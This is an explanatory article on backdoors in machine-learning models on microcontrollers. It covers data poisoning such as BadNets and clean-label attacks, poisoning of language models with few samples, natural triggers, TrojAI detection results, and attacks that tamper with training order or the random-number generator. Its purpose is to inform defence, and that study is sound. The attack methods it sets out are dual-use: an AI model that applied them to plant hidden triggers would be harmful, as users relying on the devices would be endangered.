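# Backdoors in machine learning on embedded devices: how they get in, why training seeds are hard to verify, and how engineers look for them

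## What a backdoor in an embedded model is

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained machine learning model. The model works correctly on ordinary inputs, but when a particular pattern, value or physical event (the trigger) appears, it gives a wrong output, usually one that somebody chose in advance. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) dates the first backdoor attacks to 2017 and reviews 183 papers on defences published since then. Models small enough to run inside cameras, cars, sensors and medical instruments can also have backdoors, and hardly anyone looks at these models again once the device has left the factory.

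An embedded system is a computer built into a larger device to do one job, such as running a washing machine or firing an airbag. Many embedded systems use a microcontroller, a single low-power chip that holds a processor, working memory and permanent storage. Traditionally, engineers wrote every rule the chip followed. A learned component replaces some of those rules with a model, which is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by working through examples. This is useful for tasks such as recognizing a speed-limit sign in the rain at dusk, because the sign's appearance is too hard to describe in code but photographs of it are easy to collect.

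### From photographs to a chip

A traffic-sign camera is a good running example because Celen, Zhu and Wang describe one from start to finish in *TinyML-Based Traffic Sign Recognition on MCUs*. They built it on the Raspberry Pi Pico, a small board with a 133 MHz microcontroller, 264 KB of working memory and 2 MB of flash storage, which keeps its contents without power. The camera is a laboratory prototype fixed 15 cm from the signs, so its years of service in a car are hypothetical. Its model is put on the chip in the usual way.

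The data came from a public collection of German road-sign photographs in 43 classes. Celen and colleagues give the size of the training set as both 39,166 and 39,209 images. The discrepancy doesn't harm the model, but it would be a problem for anyone trying to prove later exactly which images it was trained on. They converted the photographs to greyscale and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels.

Training ran on Google Colab, a cloud service. A training program starts with weights that are useless for the task and adjusts them slightly, over many passes through the images, until the model's answers mostly match the labels. The finished network has 19,419 parameters. The chip takes no part in training. *MiLSD* (2026), which covers a line detector for a similar chip, describes training on a workstation and running only the finished model on the device as common practice.

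The weights then have to shrink. Training uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, and a small chip works better with integers, so a conversion tool stores each weight and each intermediate value as a small integer, usually of 8 bits. This is quantisation. Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*, write it as

x_int = clamp(round(x / s + z), q_min, q_max)

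where x is the original number, s is the step size, z is an offset that keeps zero at an exact integer, and "clamp" cuts off anything outside the permitted range, here −128 to 127. Take s = 0.01 and z = 0. A weight of 0.237 becomes 24, which the chip treats as 0.24. A weight of 1.9 would become 190, which does not fit, so it becomes 127 and counts as 1.27. The model after conversion is therefore a slightly different model. What the engineer gets in return is a quarter of the storage and, by Abushahla and colleagues' figures, about a twentieth of the energy for each multiply-and-add. To choose the step sizes for the traffic-sign model, Celen (2025), in *Tiny Machine Learning for Embedded Systems*, ran 500 sample images from the training set through the converter.

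Models lose some accuracy when they are converted to run on a microcontroller. *Quantization and Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Microcontrollers* (Novac, Boukli Hacene and colleagues, 2021) reports losses on the same German signs of up to 1.1 percentage points with 8-bit integers, and 0.33 with a larger network. The chip maker STMicroelectronics reports a fall from 99.87% to 99.57% for a model on one of its own, bigger microcontrollers. Small changes at this step are so normal that they arouse no suspicion. Novac and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the chip itself, because running the test images there would have taken too long.

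The last step is to put the model into the firmware, the program stored permanently in the device. Novac and colleagues divide this into exporting the weights, generating a program that does the arithmetic, compiling that program and uploading everything to the chip. A model compiler, a tool that turns a trained model into code for a particular processor, may automate much of this. Some toolkits instead put a general interpreter on the chip, which reads the model as data. Either way, the weights are stored in the firmware as a block of constants. *Animal Re-Identification on Microcontrollers* (2025), for example, describes a model compiled into an Arduino's firmware as constant arrays.

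The finished traffic-sign model takes up 36.8 KB, needs 55 milliseconds per image and classifies 94.6% of 1,000 randomly chosen test images correctly. Building it involved photographers, labellers, a cloud service, a converter and a third-party software library. A backdoor can enter at any of these points, for instance through poisoned data or a tampered compiler.

### How a model passes its test with a backdoor inside

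Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, those without a trigger, that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which it gives the output the attacker wants. In the notation of *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), a backdoored model f gives the correct label y for an ordinary input x and the attacker's label φ(y) when x carries the trigger Δ. Most attackers in the research literature try to keep clean accuracy high and bring attack success rate as close to 100% as they can.

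Suppose a manufacturer accepts any traffic-sign model that correctly classifies at least 94% of 1,000 test photographs, and it receives two candidates. Model A is sound, but model B has a backdoor that makes it classify a stop sign as "speed limit 80" when a small yellow square is stuck on the sign. The figures are invented, except for model A's accuracy, which is the Pico camera's.

| | Model A | Model B |
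|---|---|---|
| Correct on 1,000 ordinary test images | 946 | 945 |
| Clean accuracy | 94.6% | 94.5% |
| Acceptance test (at least 94%) | pass | pass |
| Stop signs with a yellow square read as "80", out of 200 | 1 | 196 |
| Attack success rate | 0.5% | 98% |

The models differ only in the last two rows, and measuring those requires 200 photographs that nobody at the factory has any reason to take. The acceptance test contains no triggers because it measures clean accuracy, which *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) defines as a score on a held-out set of benign inputs.

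A rare trigger is unlikely to appear in a test set by chance. If one ordinary photograph in 100,000 contains something close enough to the yellow square, a test of 1,000 images has about a 1% chance of including at least one. A single such image would lower the model's score by only 0.1 points, while the random choice of 1,000 images typically moves a score of 94.6% by about 0.7 points. In use, the camera takes 55 milliseconds per image and gets through 100,000 images in about an hour and a half, so a fleet of cars could encounter the trigger every day. This is only a rough estimate, because neighbouring frames look alike.

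The definition of a backdoor from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, requires that the trigger seldom occur in normal operation, because users would otherwise notice the failures. The trigger need not be visible to people. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) describes a backdoor in a brain-computer interface whose trigger is a mathematical filter applied to the recorded signals.

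### Backdoors and their neighbours

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. The model may be sound, and the attack doesn't change it. The attacker looks for an existing weakness once the device is in use. A planted backdoor is added earlier, usually during training, and Abad and colleagues stress that it then persists for the life of the model. The attacker doesn't need to search for a weakness, because the same trigger will work on every copy of the model. The distinction isn't always clear, because some models respond to a natural trigger, one that works although nobody planted it.

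A backdoor, in the sense used here, shows up only when its trigger is present. Ordinary errors appear without one. Both versions of the Pico model, for example, do badly on the same six classes of sign, perhaps because the training set had few examples of them, and the test results show this clearly. A well-known illustration doesn't quite qualify as a backdoor for the same reason. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Holes In Machine Learning And AI*, Rob Aitken of the chip designer Arm imagines a security camera trained at the factory on one particular hat, shirt and pair of shoes, so that it doesn't register anyone dressed differently as a person. Aitken calls this a back door built with the data itself, but the camera would fail on nearly every visitor, and a test with a few ordinary people would expose it.

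Malicious code in firmware consists of instructions that the processor carries out, such as opening a network port or ignoring the sensor on a certain date. A backdoor in the weights adds no instructions, so a scanner that searches for suspicious ones won't find it. Models A and B could run on the same program and differ only in the table of numbers that the program multiplies.

Reading a model's weights does not help much in finding a backdoor. Source code has names, conditions and branches, so a patient reader can spot and question a line that tests for a yellow square, although programmers have hidden plenty in source code too. The last layer of the Pico model has 5,547 numbers, made up of 128 weights for each of the 43 signs and one offset per sign. Each weight multiplies an average that the earlier layers have computed from the whole image, and none of those averages has a name or an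 agreed meaning. Any response to the yellow square may be spread over hundreds of weights that also help to recognise signs normally. NIST warns of the same problem in the supply chain, where organisations may be unable to audit weights for vulnerabilities in the way they can often audit open-source software. A network also gives no error when its weights are wrong. Chris Rowen, head of the speech company Babblelabs, told Semiconductor Engineering that a random flipped bit will probably crash a piece of software, whereas a neural network keeps running with a slightly or completely different function.

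### Three things called a training seed

People use "seed" for several things that come before training and shape its result. Here, "training seed" covers all of them, but each also needs its own name because a backdoor enters through each differently.

A random seed is a number that starts a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that produces a long sequence that looks random but is completely determined by the seed. Training programs use that sequence to split the data and shuffle the order of the examples, among other things. In *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications*, Doran trained a recogniser of handwritten digits on two similar machines, using a standard toolkit that randomises both the split and the order. The two models had similar recognition rates but made different mistakes. Doran, who writes for engineers of safety-critical equipment, calls the result "practically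 irreproducible" and is worried by the change in which mistakes the models make. NIST lists the random number generator among the source code that an attacker might modify.

Seed examples are the first pieces of data from which somebody collects, labels or generates a larger training set. The sign collection had only 210 photographs of the 20 km/h limit sign. Celen and colleagues made three altered copies of each, changing the rotation, position, slant or brightness, which brought the total to 840. A stray mark on one of the originals can carry over to its three copies without anyone adding it to them.

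Starting weights are a model's parameters when training begins. An engineer can draw them at random, as Celen did for a comparison model, in which case they depend on a random seed. The engineer can also take them from a model that somebody else has trained, in which case the new model starts with whatever that model had learned.

### The conditions on the device

Current microcontrollers have tens to hundreds of kilobytes of working memory and a few megabytes of flash, and run on milliwatts of power, according to *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026). In *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026), a 2.7 MB model exceeded the flash of the Pico's chip by more than 900 KB. Any defence that needs a second model alongside the first has to share this space with it, and also has to work in integer arithmetic. Embedded hardware varies a great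 deal, though. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a sign recogniser for vehicles on a board with 8 GB of memory, about thirty thousand times as much as the Pico has, and a defence that works there may be impossible on the smaller chip.

A device with little memory can also keep few logs. One grey image of 32 by 32 pixels takes about a kilobyte, so at 18 images a second the Pico would fill even an empty flash in under two minutes. When the camera misreads a sign, the image that caused the mistake is therefore normally lost, even though it would be the best evidence of a trigger.

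Strangers can get physical access to embedded devices. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes an attacker who has a device for a short time, feeds false signals into the wires between the sensor and the chip, and monitors the output pins and power consumption. The paper is about adversarial examples, but the same access would let someone send a backdoor's trigger through those wires instead of placing it in front of the sensor, for example on a road sign.

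A backdoor can also remain in an embedded device for years, because cars and medical instruments stay in use for a long time, often with a poor connection or none. Semiconductor Engineering notes that even when a patch exists, not all devices will be online or within reach to receive it. These devices are also copies of one another, so they share weaknesses. In 2016 the Mirai malware, which involved no machine learning, took over several hundred thousand cameras, recorders and similar devices. MLSysBook's *Security & Privacy* recounts that many of them still had their factory passwords. A backdoor in a shared model would expose devices in much the same way, except that owners can change a password but can't remove the backdoor themselves.

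## Backdoors learned from data, planted or accidental

A model usually acquires a backdoor the same way it learns everything else, from its training data. If some of the labels are wrong in a consistent pattern, the model learns that pattern too. An attacker can plant the pattern deliberately, or it can arise by accident from how someone collected the data.

### How a few marked examples become a rule

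Take the yellow square again. An attacker slips some photographs of stop signs with a yellow square into the training set and labels them "speed limit 80". Researchers call this data poisoning. Training looks for the weights Θ that make the total error as small as possible, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write as

Θ* = argmin Σ L(F_Θ(x_i), z_i)

where x_i is a training image, z_i is its label, F_Θ(x_i) is the model's answer and L measures how far the answer is from the label. The false examples enter the sum in the same way as the honest ones.

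A toy model shows what follows. Suppose it measures only two things about a picture, whether it contains an octagon (o = 1) and whether it contains a yellow square (s = 1), and computes a score

d = −a·o + b·s

The model outputs "80" if d is positive and "stop" if d is negative. Ordinary stop signs have an octagon and no square, so training on them raises a. The model then outputs "stop" for the marked pictures too, which contradicts their labels. Lowering a would fix that, but the model would then get hundreds of ordinary stop signs wrong. Raising b doesn't affect any other picture, because only the marked ones have a square, so training raises b until it outweighs a. With a = 4 and b = 9, the usual formula for turning a score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−d), gives "80" a probability of 1.8% on an ordinary stop sign and 99.3% on one with a square.

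In an acceptance test without squares, s is always 0, so the results are the same whether b is 9 or 900. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) points out that the error on the training set doesn't reveal a backdoor in a real model either, because the model has learned the poisoned examples as well as the clean ones.

### BadNets

A real network has no ready-made input for "yellow square", so it has to learn to detect the square using the same layers that recognise signs. An attacker could easily add a second network to detect the trigger, but a customer who had specified the design would notice. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could create the backdoor by changing only the weights. In their scenario, the customer sends the training work to an outside firm and accepts any model that reaches a target accuracy on held-out data.

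They began with handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where they had checked that every ordinary image was dark. They tried all 90 ways of making the model misread one digit as another. On ordinary digits, the error was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model without the backdoor, and sometimes it was lower. On marked digits, the model gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time.

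The traffic-sign experiment used 8,612 photographs of US signs, grouped into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Gu and colleagues trained three models, each with a different trigger about the size of a Post-it note, to read a stop sign with that trigger on it as a speed limit.

| | Honest model | Yellow square | Picture of a bomb | Picture of a flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, average | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
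| Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Marked stop signs read as speed limits | not given | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

The averages would satisfy most buyers. The middle row shows that accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by between 3.6 and 12 points, which makes the attack easier to notice. A buyer who could compare the model with one without the backdoor might have questioned the drop, but the buyer in the paper checks only overall accuracy.

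Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the trigger can work on a physical sign, but not how often it does. A sticker also reduces accuracy by covering part of the sign. On signs with yellow squares, the accuracy of a model without a backdoor fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, while that of a model backdoored to give any wrong answer fell to 1.3%.

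In the sign models, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons (units that each compute one number) that became active only when the picture contained the trigger. They found these groups by comparing neuron activity on pictures with and without the trigger, which is easy for someone who already has the trigger.

### Inheriting a backdoor through starting weights

Many engineers download a model and retrain part of it on their own data. Gu and colleagues simulated an engineer who does this without knowing the model has a backdoor. They took a backdoored model for US traffic signs, kept the earlier layers, which detect shapes and colours, and trained the last layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs.

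The resulting model scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% scored by a model built from a clean US one. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other model's fell only to 70.2%. The larger drop of 25% given in the paper's abstract refers to a strengthened version, in which Gu and colleagues amplified the trigger neurons before passing the US model on. The Swedish model built from that version scored 68.3% on ordinary signs and 45.1% on triggered ones. Amplifying the neurons further reduced accuracy on triggered signs even more, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary signs, to 59.4% at the extreme, which a user might well notice.

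The backdoor probably survives retraining because the Swedish photographs contain no trigger. The trigger neurons therefore stay at or near zero, and training hardly changes a weight whose input is near zero. When the trigger does appear, those neurons send a strong signal through weights that retraining has barely adjusted. This would also explain why the trigger causes the Swedish model to make more mistakes but not to give a particular answer chosen by the attacker.

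Gu and colleagues examined the most popular source of such models in 2017, the Caffe Model Zoo, which offered 39. They found 22 entries without a checksum, a short code used to check whether a file has changed. Another model's published checksum didn't match its file. That model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspect that its author had forgotten to update the checksum.

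### Poison with correct labels

Anyone who looks through the training set can catch the attack described so far, since a stop sign labelled "80" is plainly wrong. Clean-label poisoning leaves no wrong labels to find, because the attacker marks only pictures that already belong to the target class, for example by putting a yellow square on real "80" signs, and doesn't change their labels.

This is harder to do because the contents of such an example already fit its label, as Kirci and Gursoy (2025) explain in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*. In the toy model, a genuine "80" sign is classified correctly from its own appearance, so there is little error left to push b up. Many attackers therefore also disturb the picture in ways that people can't see, so that its normal features help the model less. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses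 in Computer Vision Domain* describes this as interference with the model's internal representation of the image.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) allows a fair comparison between poisoning with false labels and poisoning with correct ones, because it tests both on the same small image classifier and the same data. The data is CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The model was about 87% accurate on clean pictures. When 1.5% of the training set was poisoned with false labels, accuracy on triggered pictures fell to 20% with one trigger and 50% with another. With correct labels, poisoning 1.5% lowered it only to 76%, and it took 5% to lower it to 42%.

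More recent attacks have closed much of that gap. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports an attack success rate of up to 95.72% on CIFAR-10 from 20 correctly labelled pictures, or 0.04% of the training set. On a 100-class set of larger photographs, 520 pictures (0.4%) gave a success rate of over 83%. Unlike many earlier clean-label attacks, it doesn't need a second model to optimise the trigger, so it demands less of the attacker. For the German sign collection behind the Pico camera, 0.04% would be about 16 photographs, though nobody has shown that the result carries over to that model. *HalluProbe* (2026) still describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker than the mislabelled kind, which is fair for the field as a whole but understates the threat from the best attack.

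### How little poison is enough

In BadNets, at least a tenth of the digit images in the training set were marked. Later attacks needed far fewer poisoned examples, and later work suggests that a bigger data set may not dilute the poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Nearly the same number of poisoned documents worked on all of them, although the largest models had trained on 20 times as much clean text. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts that number at about 250. That survey also cites an estimate that an attacker could tamper with 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images from the web, for about $60.

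Even the smallest of these language models has about 31,000 times as many parameters as the Pico's sign recogniser, so engineers can't apply the figure of 250 directly to a model as small as the recogniser. The toy model suggests why the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share of the training data. Clean examples without a square don't change b, so adding a million more of them doesn't lower it.

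In theory, one poisoned training example can be enough to plant a backdoor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves this for linear models and for a common type of neural network. The attacker doesn't need to see the clean data, but does need some overall facts about it, such as how many examples there are and how spread out they are. The proof doesn't cover whether a person sorting photographs would catch the poisoned one.

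### When seed examples grow into a data set

A few poisoned examples matter more if they are seed examples, used to generate the rest of a data set. The simplest way to enlarge a data set is to make altered copies of existing examples, as Celen and colleagues did with their images of speed-limit signs, but this also copies any planted mark.

Engineers can also use semi-supervised learning, where they label a small set of examples by hand, train a model on it, and use the model's guesses as labels for a much larger set. An attacker who can only add pictures to the unlabelled set doesn't control any labels. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) tested existing attacks in this setting by poisoning 100 pictures, or 0.2%, of CIFAR-10. One attack failed because it used pictures from the wrong classes, so the model didn't give them the label the attacker needed. Pictures from the target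 class avoid this problem, since an accurate model labels them as the attacker wants. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) found that two simple attacks on unlabelled data worked consistently. Checking the hand-labelled seed examples is therefore not enough without also checking the unlabelled data.

In active learning, the model selects the unlabelled examples that would be most useful to it, and annotators label them. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) adapts clean-label attacks to this setting, where the attacker can't change labels and has to get past the annotators. Honest, careful annotators don't prevent the attack, because it depends on them labelling the poisoned examples correctly.

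*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found hardly any poison in text that poisoned language models generated from scratch, even when as much as 40% of the models' training data was poisoned. The poisoned content covers only a small part of what one could ask a model about, and ordinary requests for training text seldom touch on it, so a new model trained on the generated text is unlikely to inherit the backdoor. The paper also describes an attack designed to spread through generated text, which succeeds, so the protection holds only against attacks that weren't designed to spread this way.

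Defenders can also use this growth. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) selects a small seed set from data that may contain poison, expands it step by step, and counts the poisoned examples in the seed and those added during expansion. A manufacturer can't make this count because, unlike the researchers, it didn't add the poison itself.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Rob Aitken's security camera registers only people in one particular outfit because the factory chose too narrow a set of training pictures, with no attacker involved. The Semiconductor Engineering article that quotes Aitken dates from 2018 or later, since it mentions Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws made public in January 2018. As he describes it, the camera fails so often that people would notice the fault. A small change would give it a proper backdoor. Suppose an orange jacket hangs on a hook in many of the factory's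 pictures of empty porches, and nobody in its pictures of people wears one. Training would link the jacket to "nobody there", just as it linked the square to "80", and the camera might miss a burglar in an orange jacket.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for natural triggers in 56 ordinary models from the internet. Most of the models classified images, and the rest handled text or program code. For each model, they searched for one fixed change, no larger than the planted triggers in earlier research, that would push as many inputs as possible into a chosen class. They had first tested the search on models with known backdoors, where it also found working triggers.

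The search found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. The best existing scanner they tried found 65. In one widely used image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs to the same wrong class. The planted trigger they compared it with was five times as large. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90% of the test reviews. In the version published in December 2024, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues count 54 models instead of 56, keep the total of 315 and call the triggers "inherent backdoors".

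Small models are also vulnerable. The 20 CIFAR-10 models included several from the MobileNet and ShuffleNet families, designed for phones and similar devices. Patches had attack success rates of 78% to 88% on these smaller models, compared with an average of 88% across all 20.

The total of 315 should be read with caution, though, because it includes triggers that replace half of the picture with half of another, such as part of an aeroplane. These worked 99.95% of the time, which Tao and colleagues say is no surprise. A person shown half a cat and half an aeroplane might hesitate too. Triggers that slightly warp the image worked only 31.5% of the time, so not every kind of planted trigger has a natural counterpart. Tao and colleagues also had the full weights and used optimisation to find their patches, most of which would never appear on a street by chance. The patches are therefore similar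 to adversarial examples, except that one fixed pattern works on nearly every input.

Tao and colleagues built natural triggers using three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five others with different designs. Most of the triggers worked more than 70% of the time, and even the weaker ones worked on around half of the test pictures, where guessing would give 10%. The models had little in common except their training data, so the data is the most likely main cause. Research on models that read computer code also implicates the data. Zhang, Tao and colleagues, in *PELICAN*, attribute natural triggers to defects in the data sets or the training. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Code Understanding*, examined 44 combinations of model, task and target and found that bias in the data was one cause, while the training procedure had little effect. They also note that users can unknowingly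 set off a natural trigger if their code happens to contain a variable name that activates it. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, report that model compilers can create natural triggers too.

### What TrojAI found in clean models

TrojAI, a US government research programme, gave competing teams batches of trained models, some with planted backdoors and some clean, and the teams built detectors to tell them apart. A detector might raise a false alarm if it found a natural trigger in a clean model.

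The programme's analysts began with the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged as backdoored. Over twelve rounds, these made up 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, and the share reached 14% in the worst rounds. Looking for what these models had in common, the analysts found that they had often undergone stronger adversarial training, which hardens a model against small malicious changes to its input. In one round, half of them had learned from the same data set, one of eleven in use. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same history weren't widely misclassified, so the analysts didn't claim to have found a cause.

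They also searched for triggers directly in models that recognise traffic signs. For each model, clean or poisoned, they optimised a patch and varied its size and position. Large patches worked on nearly everything. Small patches covering 5% to 15% of the sign were more informative, because the planted triggers had that form. On poisoned models, the search often rediscovered the planted trigger. Of the strong patches aimed at a class that the attacker had also targeted, 73% produced the attacker's own output. Once they set aside patches that overlapped with planted triggers, the clean and poisoned models looked much alike, and no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Small patches of random noise usually worked less than 10% of the time, so covering part of the sign was not enough on its own.

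The analysts concluded that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, and that natural ones weren't distorting the programme's scores. Tao and colleagues call the two kinds equally dangerous. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what they tested. Tao and colleagues counted many forms of trigger, including changes to the whole image, and used clean benchmark pictures. TrojAI compared only small patches on signs, in simulated scenes that could include rain and fog, and many of its models had some adversarial training. TrojAI's conditions are closer to those a road camera faces, but a natural trigger that works even half the time on a stop sign is still a serious fault.

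A third TrojAI study dealt with accidental patterns in training data. Its motivating example is a model that sorts satellite photographs by type of site. Schools often have football pitches and military bases seldom do, so the model may learn to associate pitches with schools. It would then mistake a base with a pitch for a school, and an army that worked this out could build a pitch to disguise a base.

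To measure such weaknesses, the analysts took a model trained on a collection of over a million satellite images and compared its error rate with and without some incidental condition, for images of the same type of site:

S = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p and p′ are the error rates in the two groups, n and n′ are the numbers of images, and p* is the error rate in both groups together. S is the difference in error rates divided by its expected random variation, and a score above about 2 or below about −2 would usually count as significant. For military sites, photographs taken between 8 and 9 in the morning gave a score of −14.3 against all other hours. The analysts had tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, which inflates the score but is very unlikely to raise its magnitude from 2 to 14. A bigger weakness is that the method treats the hour as independent of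 everything else in the picture, such as the country. It also counts all errors, not just those that give a particular wrong answer. The analysts hadn't yet checked whether models with high scores cause more false alarms, which was the original question.

In this work they replaced the term "natural trojan" with "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" implies intent.

### Why a planted trigger looks like any other feature

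Khaddaj and colleagues argue that detectors can't in general separate planted backdoors from accidental ones, however much they improve. They start with two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted hats onto some of the cats in the training data and left the labels alone. Putting a hat on another animal then made the model more likely to answer "cat". In the second, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a photograph was still enough to make the model answer "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that antlers have a similar effect for "deer" in CIFAR-10.

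Their argument is roughly as follows. A feature is anything that is either present or absent in a picture, such as cat ears or a yellow square. A planted trigger is then just another feature that goes along with a label. Two data sets could be identical down to the last pixel even though an attacker made one by adding hats to cats and the other came from a photographer who likes cats in hats. A detector given only the data, or a model trained on it, must classify both data sets the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. Avoiding this error requires knowing something in advance about what untampered pictures look like, and nobody has a good mathematical description of that.

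A planted backdoor can also use triggers that already occur in the data. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) searched ImageNet for everyday objects that appear alongside other things often enough to serve as triggers, and showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor with them by relabelling existing photographs, without adding new pictures or marking the existing ones.

Every defence must therefore make an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues list the ones in use. Some defences assume that poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones in the model's internal representation, but an attacker who knows this can make them blend in. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. Another approach assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones, but suitable clean-label poison can. A defence can also assume that the model can do well using only features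 that appear in many examples, but real data sets contain important features that are rare.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average score on examples with some feature when exactly k other training examples have it. The strength of the feature is how much one more example adds:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

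For a trigger, g(0) is low because a model that has never seen the trigger doesn't give the attacker's answer. If the attack works, g is high once the training set includes all the poisoned examples, so the curve must climb steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature is stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender has no reason to target the planted one first.

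To test this, they poisoned CIFAR-10 in eight different ways. For each, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of the data, estimated how much each training example affected the models' answers on the others, and looked for groups of examples that strongly reinforced one another. They measured success by the chance that a random poisoned example ranks above a random clean one, which would be 50% for random guessing. To check the assumption itself, they also gave the method the true list of poisoned examples, and it scored at least 97% in seven cases and 60.9% in the eighth.

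The eighth case failed because the researchers had poisoned 5% of the data with an easily learned trigger, and a random half of the data still contained over a thousand poisoned pictures. The model had already learned the trigger from these, so one more example added nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. The steep part of the curve was at a smaller number of poisoned pictures. When they used random subsets of 30% instead of 50%, the score rose to over 99%. A defender who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned wouldn't know which subset size to choose.

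Without the list of poisoned examples, the method scored between 74% and 96%, which was still good enough for a defence. Deleting the highest-ranking tenth of the examples (a fifth in the heavily poisoned case) and retraining brought accuracy on triggered pictures back to between 83% and 85% every time. Clean accuracy dropped by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An older method, which assumes that poison doesn't help with clean examples, did slightly better in six of the eight cases. It did worse in the other two, both clean-label attacks, and recovered only 71% in one of them.

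The assumption holds up well on one small data set, but the method requires training 100,000 models. That may be practical for a sign recogniser with only 19,419 parameters. If each run took a minute, one computer would finish in about ten weeks. The main obstacle for a device maker is that the method needs the training data, which a company that bought a finished model seldom has. The method also deletes a tenth of the data whether or not any of it is poisoned. On a clean data set, it would remove examples of the strongest legitimate feature, and the engineer could not tell from its output that this had happened.

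### What an alarm tells the engineer

Researchers who test detectors can partly avoid this problem. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), researchers planted backdoors by adding pictures of an unrelated kind of object to a class. They first ruled out the kind of object that a clean model already confused most with that class, because it was nearly a natural trigger. A manufacturer's models still include such cases.

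When planted backdoors are rare, most of a detector's alarms can come from clean models. Suppose, using invented figures, that one supplied model in a hundred has a planted backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 7% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 9 with planted backdoors and about 69 clean ones, so only about one alarm in nine would involve an attacker. Some of the 69 would be detector mistakes, and others would be natural triggers that really do work.

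An engineer can tell these last two apart by putting the suspected trigger on fresh photographs and counting the errors. If the camera reads stop signs with a yellow square as "80", it has a dangerous fault and shouldn't ship, whatever the fault's origin. Semiconductor Engineering likewise notes that an outsider can use a hidden flaw "regardless of whether they planted it there or just stumbled across it". The test can't show whether the fault was planted or accidental. Before accusing a supplier, the engineer needs evidence from outside the model, such as a batch of mislabelled stop signs in the training set and a record of who added them.

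## How a random seed can carry a backdoor

An attacker who tampers with the random numbers used in training leaves the photographs, labels and training method as the customer specified them. The training set then contains no evidence, such as mislabelled stop signs, that somebody could find and trace.

### What the random numbers decide

A training program uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the examples. It also uses them in augmentation to choose how to alter copies of the examples, as with the speed-limit signs. Many programs also use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any one unit.

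The order of the examples matters because training adjusts the weights after each small batch, and each adjustment starts from the weights left by the previous one. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) measured how much damage an attacker can do by changing only the order, for instance by sorting the examples from low error to high. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 79.96 percentage points, to 10.55%. The same ordering lowered accuracy by only 2.37 points in another test, so the damage depends heavily on the model and the data.

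An acceptance test would catch a loss of 80 points. To plant a backdoor this way, an attacker would need to find clean examples that together push the weights in the same direction as a poisoned example would. This takes more precision than wrecking the model, but anyone inspecting the data set would find only genuine pictures with correct labels.

In one thought experiment, an attacker uses augmentation to plant a backdoor more directly. Suppose a program darkens each of 840 pictures of the 20 km/h sign with a probability of one half. A tampered random number generator could make the program darken nearly all of them and leave the other signs bright. The model would then learn to associate darkness with "20", and a shadow could act as the trigger. In a similar thought experiment, an attacker who controls dropout could choose which units learn from which examples.

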